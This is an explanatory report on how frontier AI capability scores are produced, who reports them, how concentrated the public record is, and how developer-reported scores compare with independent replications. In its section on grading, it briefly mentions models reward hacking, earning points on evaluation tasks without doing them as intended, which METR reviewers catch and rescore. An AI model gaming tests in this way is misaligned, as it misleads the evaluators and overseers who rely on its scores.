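# Who measures frontier AI capability: dependence on single evaluators and on developers' own results

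## How a capability score is made and who makes it

Capability evaluation tests what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model. Investors read them as a sign of how fast the technology is advancing, and government institutes test models for skills that would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

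Most of what the public knows about frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, comes from the companies that build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from a handful of outside groups. On some questions, a single outside group supplies most of the evidence. A company typically reports its own tests in a system card, a document it publishes when it releases a model. A score depends on many decisions besides the design of the model, so knowing how people produced it helps in judging how much to trust it.

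### The steps behind a score

Suppose a website lists a new model's score as 72% on a benchmark of 200 programming problems. This example is invented, but real scores come about the same way.

Somebody first wrote the 200 problems, decided what would count as a solution, and chose whether to publish the problems or keep them private. Somebody also paid for this work.

Next, an evaluator runs the model using a harness, the software that gives the model its prompts and tools, runs the tasks and collects the answers. (For agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps, many authors call it a scaffold.) The research group Epoch AI reports that four common pieces of test software each word the instructions differently even for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Their default temperature, a setting for how much randomness enters a model's answers, ranges from 0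 to 1. These choices make little difference to a modern model on such a simple test, but they matter more for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for models to fix, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changes the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

Choices like these are part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated tries or more computation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one such routine. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they pick a scaffold and fix spurious failures. The scaffold may be one that a developer built, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. They then run every task in a larger, separate set six independent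 times. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Too little elicitation understates what a model can do, while a scaffold tailored to one model and one test can overstate it, and no rule sets the right amount.

Evaluators don't control the whole process, because most reach a model through an API, a programming interface that the developer or a hosting company runs. When Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosting companies, some companies returned empty or truncated answers, which lowered the scores.

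Evaluators then grade the answers. For programming problems, they usually run the model's code against automated tests, and for multiple-choice questions a simple text search is enough. Many use another AI model to grade open answers, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can shift the score considerably. Human reviewers at METR also check runs with signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns points without doing the task as intended, and rescore them where necessary.

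Finally, the evaluator decides whether and when to release the 72%, and an aggregator, a site that gathers results from many places, lists it. Details tend to get lost at this stage. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark, to an accuracy score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on a variant called MATH-500. Someone who saw only that statement could easily take the figure for OpenAI's own result on the whole benchmark.

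### Provenance

A score's provenance is the record of who wrote and funded the test, who ran it, who graded the answers and who reported the result. Reuel and colleagues use the word only for who reported a result and whether that party was the model's developer or independent. Their narrower definition is practical, since they could apply it to about 100,000 results from existing sources, but it leaves out most of these roles.

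Take the invented score again, and suppose that an outside laboratory ran the test. An aggregator would label the result "third-party", and correctly. The full record could still look like this:

| Role | Who filled it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the tasks | University researchers, on a contract from the model's developer |
| Paid for the tasks | The developer |
| Ran the model | The outside laboratory |
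| Chose the settings | The laboratory, on the developer's recommendation |
| Graded the answers | Another model that the developer sells |
| Published the score | The outside laboratory |

The developer appears in four of the six rows. The 72% could still be right, and the laboratory might well have reached it without help. But the score is less of a check on the developer than a reader would expect from its label, and the reader needs the full record to find that out.

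Milder versions of this are ordinary practice. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) at a temperature of 0.6 unless the developer recommends another, and takes the limit on output length from the developer. There is good reason for this, since a model may do badly at a setting its makers never intended, but it means that developers supply some of the settings for tests of their own models. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis grades with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It uses judges from three companies in order to reduce bias towards any one family of models, but all three companies also have models under test.

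People who maintain databases of results have run into the same difficulty. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format for recording evaluations. One field shows whether a score came from an actual run or from a document such as a paper or a leaderboard, and another gives the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer. In *Review summary*, a collection of comments on the format from EvalEval, the research coalition behind it, one commenter asked what to enter when OpenAI made the model, the benchmark and the evaluation. The commenter proposed naming the evaluator, dataset creator, model creator and record contributor separately. That would remove most of the ambiguity, though the commenter conceded that different people would spell the names differently. Aggregators cause related confusion, and one proposed correction distinguishes the site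 LLM Stats from the organization that produced each score.

### Developer-reported, third-party and collaborative results

A developer-reported, or first-party, result is a score that the company behind the model produced and published. A third-party result comes from an outside body. Reuel and colleagues also include a category for collaborative results, which suits work shared between a developer and an outside body.

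Developers and outside evaluators can share the work in quite different ways. In autumn 2026 METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using the company's internal data. METR wrote the conclusions, but Anthropic held the evidence and, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts, had the right to redact non-public information from the report. With system cards, the outside body can do the testing while the developer publishes the findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) points to vulnerabilities that a British government institute found and that OpenAI and Anthropic then listed in their own documents.

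Some scores are hard to classify as self-reported or third-party. Epoch AI compared companies' own GPQA scores with results from its own runs, but the French company Mistral had not reported a score for its model Mistral Large. Epoch AI instead used a third-party evaluator's score that Mistral had endorsed, and counted it as self-reported. Strictly, it is a third-party result because Mistral did not produce it.

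### What provenance leaves open

A score can be a poor guide to what a model can do, no matter who runs the test. It also depends on the test's validity, which is whether the test measures the ability people take it to measure. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. METR cautions that a model able to finish an eight-hour task of this kind cannot necessarily do eight hours of a professional's work, which depends on other people and on knowledge of the job.

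Contamination is a separate problem. If a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, a high score partly reflects memory. Epoch AI warns of this for MATH Level 5, a benchmark it runs itself, because many developers have trained their models on similar mathematics. Running a benchmark independently does not remove the material from the training data. Keeping the tasks private helps, but then outsiders cannot inspect the questions.

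Who ran a test also doesn't determine whether it is reproducible, meaning that somebody else could run it again. For that, Reuel and colleagues require at least a record of the temperature and maximum output length, and for agents also the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. An outside evaluator could publish none of these details even if a developer publishes them all. Outside evaluators also make plain errors. Batzner and colleagues repeated some tests from HELM, a public evaluation suite from Stanford University. On one reasoning test, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained empty answers with scores of zero, while the repeat run produced real answers with low scores above zero.

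### The bodies that do the testing

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. According to Business Standard, it began in 2022 under Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR runs models on its own suite of more than a hundred tasks and pays skilled people to attempt most of them. This lets it express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that the model finishes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, though they give it access to models and free use of them.

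Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. When a benchmark would cost too much to run, it takes scores from official leaderboards or primary sources and lists the source of each. It acknowledges that it knows less about how others obtained these scores.

Unlike Epoch AI, which borrows scores from others, Artificial Analysis runs nine evaluations itself. It combines the results into its Intelligence Index, a capability index, meaning a single number per model that summarises many benchmarks. Some of the tasks are its own, and others come from companies such as Zapier, which makes software for automating office work, and Surge AI. For one science benchmark, CritPt, the benchmark's official server grades the answers.

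Arena leaderboards instead rely on the public to write the tasks and grade the answers. A user enters a request, two models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Members of the research group LMSYS and the University of California, Berkeley launched the original, Chatbot Arena, in May 2023, and LMSYS (2024) counted over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models. It later became LMArena and then Arena. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, and see the results in private. The public leaderboard lists only models that people can use or that the developer has promised to release within two weeks.

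The last two on the list are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself and has no direct regulatory powers. Its American counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models before and after release under agreements with developers, and in May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The following month, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments but testing continued, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.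 The centre had still not resumed publication in November, when Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* appeared.

### Two kinds of dependence

The public record relies heavily on developers' own results. A company chooses which tests to run on its model, how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, and which scores to publish. Before release, outsiders can test only what the company lets them. This reliance would matter less if others routinely repeated the tests, but Reuel and colleagues found that more than one party had reported results for under 2% of the model-benchmark pairs they examined.

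The record also depends on a single outside programme for some questions, and the clearest case is METR's time-horizon chart. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, published in April 2026, describes how closely researchers and investors study the chart, which comes from a nonprofit with about 30 staff, and how OpenAI and Anthropic compete to score well on it. More testing by METR would make the public less reliant on developers but more reliant on METR. That would be a problem even if METR's independence were beyond question, because any mistake in its tasks or calculations affects everyone who uses the chart. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical method that had affected its measurements.

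## How concentrated the public record is

Outside groups produced most of the scores in a public collection of more than 100,000 AI test results. On the day a company releases a model, however, the company itself seems to supply most of the scores that people see. The evidence for this second claim is much weaker.

### Measures of concentration

The developer-reported share is the fraction of scores in a collection that companies reported for their own models. It does not measure how the remaining scores are divided among outside evaluators. If the share is 10%, the other 90% could come from fifty laboratories or from one.

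The single-party share is the fraction of model-benchmark pairs, such as GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, for which only one party has reported a score. A reader who doubts one of those scores has no score from anyone else to compare it with.

The effective number of sources summarises how evenly the sources divide a collection. If the sources supply shares s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, it equals

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

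Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Here it is roughly the chance that two scores picked at random come from the same source. Its inverse, the effective number of sources, is 4 when four sources each supply a quarter of the scores. If one of the four supplies 97% and the others 1% each, the effective number is about 1.06, and for most purposes the collection has one source.

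These measures can diverge. Suppose two independent laboratories publish 1,000 scores each but never use the same benchmark. The developer-reported share is zero and the effective number of sources is 2, yet the single-party share is 100%, because neither laboratory has checked any of the other's results.

### A worked example

Sam Donahue compared developers' scores with independent ones to study the gap between American and Chinese models. Donahue explains in *About This Project* that the work came out of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which offers research fellowships. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists the scores the project had collected by 21 March 2026. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 from its own tests. LLM Stats supplied 2,315 gathered from developers' papers and announcements. Epoch AI's database supplied 353, of which 177 came from developers and 176 from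 external evaluations.

If all developers count as one source, the calculation looks like this:

| Source | Scores | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 5,031 | 65.3% | 0.4270 |
| Developers (2,315 + 177) | 2,492 | 32.4% | 0.1048 |
| External evaluations in Epoch AI's database | 176 | 2.3% | 0.0005 |
| Total | 7,699 | 100% | 0.5323 |

The developer-reported share is about 32%. The effective number of sources is 1 divided by 0.5323, or about 1.9.

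That figure illustrates the measure but does not estimate how concentrated the whole public record is. Donahue chose three databases suited to comparing developers with outsiders, and they leave out Arena's votes, METR's time horizons, the government institutes and most academic leaderboards. The databases can also overlap, since LLM Stats and Epoch AI may both have copied a score from the same announcement. But even if all 177 developer-reported scores in Epoch AI's database were duplicates, removing them would lower the effective number only to about 1.84.

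Pooling the developers is more debatable. It makes sense for measuring how much of the record comes from companies with a product to sell, but a count of the organisations that produce scores should separate them, because OpenAI and Alibaba, for example, don't coordinate their testing. The choice makes only a modest difference in this example. Artificial Analysis alone contributes 0.427 to the sum, so the effective number cannot rise above about 2.3, however finely the developers are split.

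The same collection contains very few repeated tests. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) covered 447 models and 291 benchmarks but ended with only 194 pairs of scores that it could verify as comparable. It says it lost most of its data because most benchmarks had scores from only one source. The 388 scores in those pairs are about 5% of the collection, and the developers' scores among them averaged 5 percentage points higher. Some overlapping scores were also excluded because they referred to different versions of a model or benchmark, so the number of repeated tests is a little higher than 194.

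### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues measured a much larger part of the record. Their Evaluation Cards project takes results from Every Eval Ever, the shared datastore that Batzner and colleagues describe. The datastore collects results from leaderboards, papers, the logs of testing software and direct contributions. Software then matches different names for the same model or benchmark, splits combined scores into their parts, and labels each result with who reported it and which settings were recorded.

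On 4 June 2026 the collection held 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results. In a guide it wrote for the project's website that month, the EvalEval Coalition said that the models came from 820 developers and that only 31 organisations had reported the results.

Reuel and colleagues found 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a score. About 900 pairings had scores from more than one party. Only 180, or roughly 0.4% of the total, had scores from both a developer and a third party, so that the developer's result could be checked.

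Popular benchmarks more often have results from several organisations for the same model, but mostly because outsiders repeat each other's tests. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, had results for 401 models. Two or more organisations had reported on 166 of them (41%). Only 12 (3%) had both a developer's score and an outside one, while 383 had only outside scores.

Where several parties had reported scores, Reuel and colleagues checked whether the scores differed by more than 5% of the benchmark's scale, or 5 points on a test scored from 0 to 100. The scores differed by more than that in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%), where a group is a set of scores from several organisations for one model on one benchmark and one metric. But Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 7.2% of all the pairings with more than one party.

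The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. There were only 181 groups of comparable scores for about 900 pairings, so at least four in five pairings had no such group. Those pairings are apparently counted as free of divergence in the lower figure. The 51.9% is therefore more informative, but its sample is small and unusual. Organisations tend to repeat tests on well-known models and benchmarks, so the figure does not imply that half of all published scores would change if somebody repeated the tests.

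The audit also checked each record for the settings that Reuel and colleagues require for reproducibility. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. On the 180 pairings with scores from both developers and third parties, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

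Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gap is worse in developers' own reporting. That describes the database fairly, but it is weaker evidence about what developers disclose. Batzner and colleagues note that papers are a common source of results and that each uses its own format, which software cannot read directly. An outside evaluator who submits logs from standard testing software includes the settings automatically, whereas a developer may have published the same settings in a footnote that nobody copied into the database. This could explain some of the difference between 0.0% and 16.6%.

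Similar doubts apply to the 98.2%. The datastore contains what people have contributed or scraped, and Reuel and colleagues say it is not a census. They list FrontierMath among the benchmarks for which GPT-5 had only developer-reported results, but Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself, so that entry may reflect a gap in the datastore rather than a lack of outside tests.

Name matching is another source of error. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software was right for 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. If it splits one benchmark into two, a repeated test looks like two unrelated ones, which raises the single-party share. If it merges two benchmarks, it can create false disagreements between scores. An ambiguous model name can do the same. On MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2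 is a family of models of very different sizes, so they may have tested different ones.

None of these errors seems large enough to overturn the main result. Even if the true number of repeated pairings were five times as high, more than 90% of pairings would still have a single reporter.

### How the figures had changed by November

The project's website updates as new results arrive. On 11 November 2026 its homepage, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, showed rather different numbers:

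| | 4 June 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 50,461 | 134,652 |
| Combinations with at least one setting missing | 96.5% | 78% |
| Groups in which parties' scores diverged | 51.9% (94 of 181) | 21% |

The homepage also gave a split by reporter: 92% of the combinations were third-party and 8% were first-party.

The sources don't support reading the table as evidence that evaluators are disclosing more and agreeing more often. The collection had grown to more than two and a half times its June size, and its make-up may have changed as much as its size. One family of benchmarks, aiXamine, accounted for 311 benchmarks on the November homepage, about half as many as the whole collection had contained in June. A few large contributions from organisations that document their runs well would raise the overall level of disclosure, even if no other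 evaluator disclosed more.

The divergence rate could likewise have fallen to 21% without any of the old disagreements going away. The homepage doesn't give the number of groups behind that figure, but the 94 groups that diverged in June would make up 21% of about 450 groups. Adding about 270 groups with agreeing scores would therefore have lowered the rate this far. Better matching of names could also have removed some false disagreements.

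The test for missing settings may have changed too. EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* asks developers for the same items as the June paper, such as temperature and maximum output length. The guide with the June counts instead lists prompts, decoding settings, harness version, random seeds and code, and the November homepage refers to every setup item "that applies" to a result. A longer list would normally make more results fail, so it cannot explain the fall from 96.5% to 78% on its own, but exempting some results from some items could. The coalition warns that the numbers will change over time and asks people to cite the snapshot they saw.

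Little of this affects the split between developers and outsiders, which is lopsided enough that a good deal of error would not overturn it. The divergence rate is much less certain. The two snapshots show only that it depends heavily on which results are in the collection.

### What people see when a model comes out

Most people learn about a new model from the company's announcement, or from a news report that draws on it, rather than from a database. The company decides which tests the announcement mentions.

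Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded which benchmarks companies included in their 2025 model announcements. They selected eleven model builders, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, based on their standing on Chatbot Arena and in Stanford University's AI Index. For each of 139 releases, they read the main announcement and noted every benchmark by hand. They left out system cards and research papers because they wanted to study what companies tell the general public. The resulting dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks.

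Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with just one model. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which featured in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The fifteenth most common featured in 16%. A reader comparing two companies' announcements would often find only a few tests in common, and would have a score from only one company for the rest.

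Baack and colleagues also found 36 benchmarks, about 16% of the total, that a builder had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. OpenAI had highlighted ten of its own. Of the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% worked in industry, 39.0% in academia and 0.4% in government, with most of the rest at non-profits. The industry share was 49.3% for benchmarks released in 2025 and 64.5% for those that Western builders highlighted. An author in industry may not work for the company whose model is being tested, so the 36 benchmarks are better evidence of dependence than the authors' affiliations.

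Baack and colleagues see a decline in independent benchmarks, but their data cover only one year of announcements. Companies may include their own new benchmarks in announcements sooner than they include new ones from universities. If so, the newest benchmarks would always appear to come more often from industry than older ones do.

The dataset records which benchmarks a company mentioned, but not who ran the tests. It is therefore good evidence that developers control the selection of benchmarks, but only indirect evidence that they produced the scores.

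*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) deals more directly with who ran the tests, though for a different group of models. It covers technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Türkoğlu found 64 suitable reports, dating from 2020 onwards, for models in a widely used software library in November 2026, and randomly sampled 40 of them.

Eight of the 40 reports contained an evaluation by a third party. Four of the 14 reports from before 2024 had one, compared with four of the 26 from 2024 onwards, so there is no sign of improvement over time. These numbers are small, and the sample includes many modest research models as well as well-known ones such as DeepSeek-V3. But open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to test, so one might have expected more third-party evaluations.

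Türkoğlu also looked at where the reports got their scores for rival models. Twenty-two copied some or all of these scores from other reports, and eight reran all the rivals under a single setup. The other ten did neither or gave too little information to tell.

Copied scores complicate any count of sources. If company B copies company A's score into its own report, two documents contain the figure but only one test took place. Retesting a rival's model is better for comparison, but the results can be third-party without being disinterested. When Mistral tested Meta's Llama models for its Mistral 7B report, its Llama results were third-party because it had not built Llama, but it had an obvious interest in how they came out.

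Two AI models read and coded the 40 reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a script confirmed that the passages they quoted appear in the reports. No person has checked the coding. The first two models agreed on 93% of the reports when coding third-party evaluation and on 82% when coding copied scores, so the count of eight for third-party evaluation is probably close to right, and the count of 22 for copied scores could be off by a few.

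Outside testing before release is more common for the strongest closed models, but the results mostly reach the public through the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they appear most often in system cards and related publications. These documents often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. METR and the security firm Irregular have sometimes published more themselves. Otherwise, the developer decides how much of an outside finding readers see on release day.

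### Four ways to count

If every score counts equally, third parties dominate, with 92% of the scores in the Evaluation Cards collection in November. Much of this comes from leaderboards that test many models. Someone who runs six benchmarks on 1,000 open models for a leaderboard adds 6,000 third-party scores, while a company that announces a model with scores on 30 benchmarks adds 30 developer-reported ones. Most of the leaderboard's scores are for models that few people have heard of, and no one may ever look those scores up.

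The developer-reported share also depends on which sources a dataset includes. It is 8% in the Evaluation Cards data and 32% in SPAR's, largely because LLM Stats, one of SPAR's three sources, exists to gather developers' scores. Labelling can shift the figure further. Reuel and colleagues list LLM Stats as one of three organisations with a score for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500. If the Evaluation Cards database labels copied scores like this one as third-party, the true developer-reported share is somewhat above 8%, though no plausible correction would raise it above half.

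A count limited to frontier models would be more relevant to most readers, but nobody appears to have published one. Batzner and colleagues found that five companies had built 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems in their datastore. But the 25 most frequently evaluated models account for barely a quarter of all results, so averages over the whole collection mostly describe other models.

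Reuel and colleagues give a full breakdown for only one frontier model, GPT-5. Nineteen organisations had reported 213 results for it by June 2026, and 27 of these (13%) came from OpenAI. This suggests that outsiders provide most of the scores for famous models too, and that many more outsiders report results for famous models than for obscure ones. However, GPT-5 is a single example, and an old one for this field. OpenAI had released it ten months earlier, so outsiders had plenty of time to report results.

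How often developers are the only source also depends on the type of test. They were the only reporters in 15.1% of cases for benchmarks that test agents and in 0.8% of cases for safety benchmarks. The low figure for safety fits with Baack and colleagues' finding that the 2025 announcements featured no benchmarks on bias, harm or safety. Developers report such tests mainly in system cards, if at all, and the public results come from others. Developers supply more of the record on agents' abilities, which companies now compete on hardest.

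The balance is probably quite different for scores at release. Outsiders without early access can only start testing once the model is available, and testing takes time. Until they finish, readers have only the developer's figures and any outside results the developer has included or permitted. The studies of announcements and technical reports are consistent with this, but neither gives the share of release-day scores that came from developers. Baack and colleagues counted benchmarks without recording who ran them. Türkoğlu recorded only whether a report had any third-party evaluation, so a report with one outside score among fifty counts the same as a report with forty.

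Measuring how concentrated the public record is would take fairly little work. A researcher could list recent releases, record who ran each score in the announcement, and repeat the count after, say, one month and six months. The repeated counts would also show how long the public typically waits for a check on a developer's claim, which none of the existing snapshots can show.

Finally, one could weight each score by how often people cite it. This comes closest to measuring what the public relies on, but it is also the count we know least about. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that the numbers from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis are not the ones the wider community cites most. That is plausible, since a company's announcement reaches many more people than an evaluator's website. But nobody seems to have counted the citations, and METR's chart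 is an outside measurement that has become very widely known.

Weighting scores by how often people cite them could easily change the result. In SPAR's collection, Artificial Analysis has about twice as many scores as all the developers together. If people cited the average developer-reported score just over twice as often as the average Artificial Analysis score, developers and Artificial Analysis would be cited equally often. If they cited it ten times as often, and cited the external evaluations in Epoch AI's database no more often than those of Artificial Analysis, developers would account for about 83% of citations, and the effective number of sources would fall from 1.9 to 1.4. These ratios are hypothetical, and finding the real ones would mean sampling news reports, policy papers and research articles and tracing each score they quote back to whoever ran the test.

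## Whether developers' scores hold up when others repeat the test

Companies supply many of the scores that people see when a model comes out, and they have a reason to want high ones. Outsiders who have repeated a simple public test on the same model have usually come within a few points of the company's score. The larger gaps have arisen when a company tested one version of a model and released another, or chose which results to show.

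### The argument from incentives

The argument against relying on developers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company gains from high scores for its own models.
2. The company decides which tests to run, how to run them and which results to publish.
3. Outsiders rarely repeat the tests, so they rarely catch an exaggeration.
4. The published scores are therefore too high on average.

Topping a leaderboard can help a company win customers and sometimes recruit engineers, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. On tests of dangerous abilities, though, a low score often suits the company better because it makes a model easier to release.

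Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* disputes an early OpenAI study, which reported that GPT-4 had no significant effect on how well people could plan a biological attack. OpenAI split the task into five stages and applied a statistical correction meant for five unrelated questions. Chan argues that the stages were parts of a single task, and that adding the results together would have shown a significant benefit for people with some expertise. If so, OpenAI's method made GPT-4 look less capable than it was.

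Companies control their own testing, and outsiders rarely repeat it, but a company can't know in advance which tests they will repeat. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, and a false score on a famous test would be embarrassing. The temptation to exaggerate should be strongest where outsiders can't check, as with a private test or an unreleased version of a model.

The conclusion treats two different claims as one. The first is that someone else who ran the same test on the same model would get a lower score than the company reported. The second is that the reported scores are accurate, but the company picked the ones that make its model look good.

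Choosing which results to publish can have a large effect even if every number is right. Suppose two models are equally good on average over 30 benchmarks, but the gap between their scores varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one company publishes only the ten comparisons that favour its model most, the model will appear about 5.5 points better than its rival, even though an outsider who repeated all ten tests could confirm every figure.

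In July 2024, Chan thought that selection was the main problem. Chan considered specific claims about benchmark scores almost always correct, but the headlines that companies build from them often misleading.

### The same model on the same test

Epoch AI checked whether developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, were inflated. For each of eight developers, it chose the best performer among the models it had already run. It then compared its own scores with those in the developers' papers, blog posts or documentation.

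| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
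| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error measures how far Epoch AI's score might be off by chance. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives a z-statistic, which is conventionally significant if it is above 1.96 or below -1.96. GPT-5's is 0.55. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large have the largest, each with an absolute value of exactly 1. None of the eight differences is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

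These tests could easily have missed a small bias. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a developer's score has to be about 5 points above the outside score for the difference to be significant. If all eight developers had inflated their scores by 2 points, each test would have had a one-in-eight chance of detecting it, and the chance that all eight missed it would have been about one in three.

Across all the pairs, the developers' scores average 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +2.5 if the errors are independent. Excluding Mistral's figure, which came from an outside evaluator, raises the average difference to 1.1 points. Six of the seven remaining scores are higher than Epoch AI's, which would happen by chance about one time in sixteen. This is strong evidence against inflation of 5 or 10 points on this benchmark, but the data are compatible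 with inflation of a point or two.

The standard errors are probably also too large for comparing the two parties' scores. An error of 2 to 3 points mostly reflects which 198 questions happened to be in the benchmark. Both parties used the same questions, so much of that error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Comparing the answers question by question could reveal a much smaller bias, but developers would have to publish their models' individual answers.

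A second outside evaluator, the American government institute CAISI, got slightly higher scores than the developers did. Its late-2025 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking also listed GPQA scores of 86.9% for GPT-5 and 72.6% for DeepSeek R1. CAISI's and Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5 differ by 2.4 points, twice the difference between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's.

However, GPQA Diamond is a favourable case because it is public and multiple-choice, and leaves testers few decisions about how to run it. The sample also includes only one strong model per developer, so it provides little evidence about how carefully companies report on their weaker models.

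SPAR's comparison is broader and less favourable. Across 194 matched pairs covering 15 benchmarks, SPAR found an average gap of 5.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). It found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers, though the p-value is 0.29 on its home page and 0.13 in Donahue's description of the project.

The distribution of gaps is skewed to the right, and a minority of very large gaps pulls up the mean, so a typical developer's score may be less than 5 points too high. An interval of that width from 194 pairs also implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. SPAR's methodology page gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, whose developer reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond, while Artificial Analysis reported 83.5%. The page calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the overall mean. The gap may well be typical of the pairs, but it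 is far below the mean of 5 points.

Very large gaps between two parties' scores often arise because they tested in different ways. SPAR tried to screen out such pairs by checking whether the model, benchmark and method matched. A single AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the checking, and developers often publish too few details of their settings for a firm judgement. SPAR's own audit found 27 problems with the method. The serious ones include a bias towards the reasoning versions of models, rough rules for converting scores to a common scale, and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers.

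The 5 points are best understood as the average gap between the scores companies get when they test their own models and the scores outsiders get. Some of that gap may be due to exaggeration, but the study cannot show how much.

### Which version, and under which conditions

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark on which the next-best model had scored about 2%. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said it had used “aggressive test-time compute settings”, meaning the model had a lot of computation for each problem. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got around 10%, BusinessGhana reports.

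Luck in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain much of the 15-point gap. Epoch AI tested on 290 problems and suggested that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. With samples of that size, the gap is about four standard errors. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computation.

The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles and had tested o3 before release, said every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

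OpenAI's 25% score may have been accurate for the system it tested, and its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. But the model customers could use in April was a different one, and OpenAI's headline score was about two and a half times what Epoch AI measured for it.

That same month, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score that put it second on Chatbot Arena. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that score, and the version Meta released for download ranked about 32nd when the leaderboard added it. Meta admitted that it had promoted scores from a different version, according to BusinessGhana. Forlini writes that the company denied artificially boosting its scores, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted Meta had "fudged" the results.

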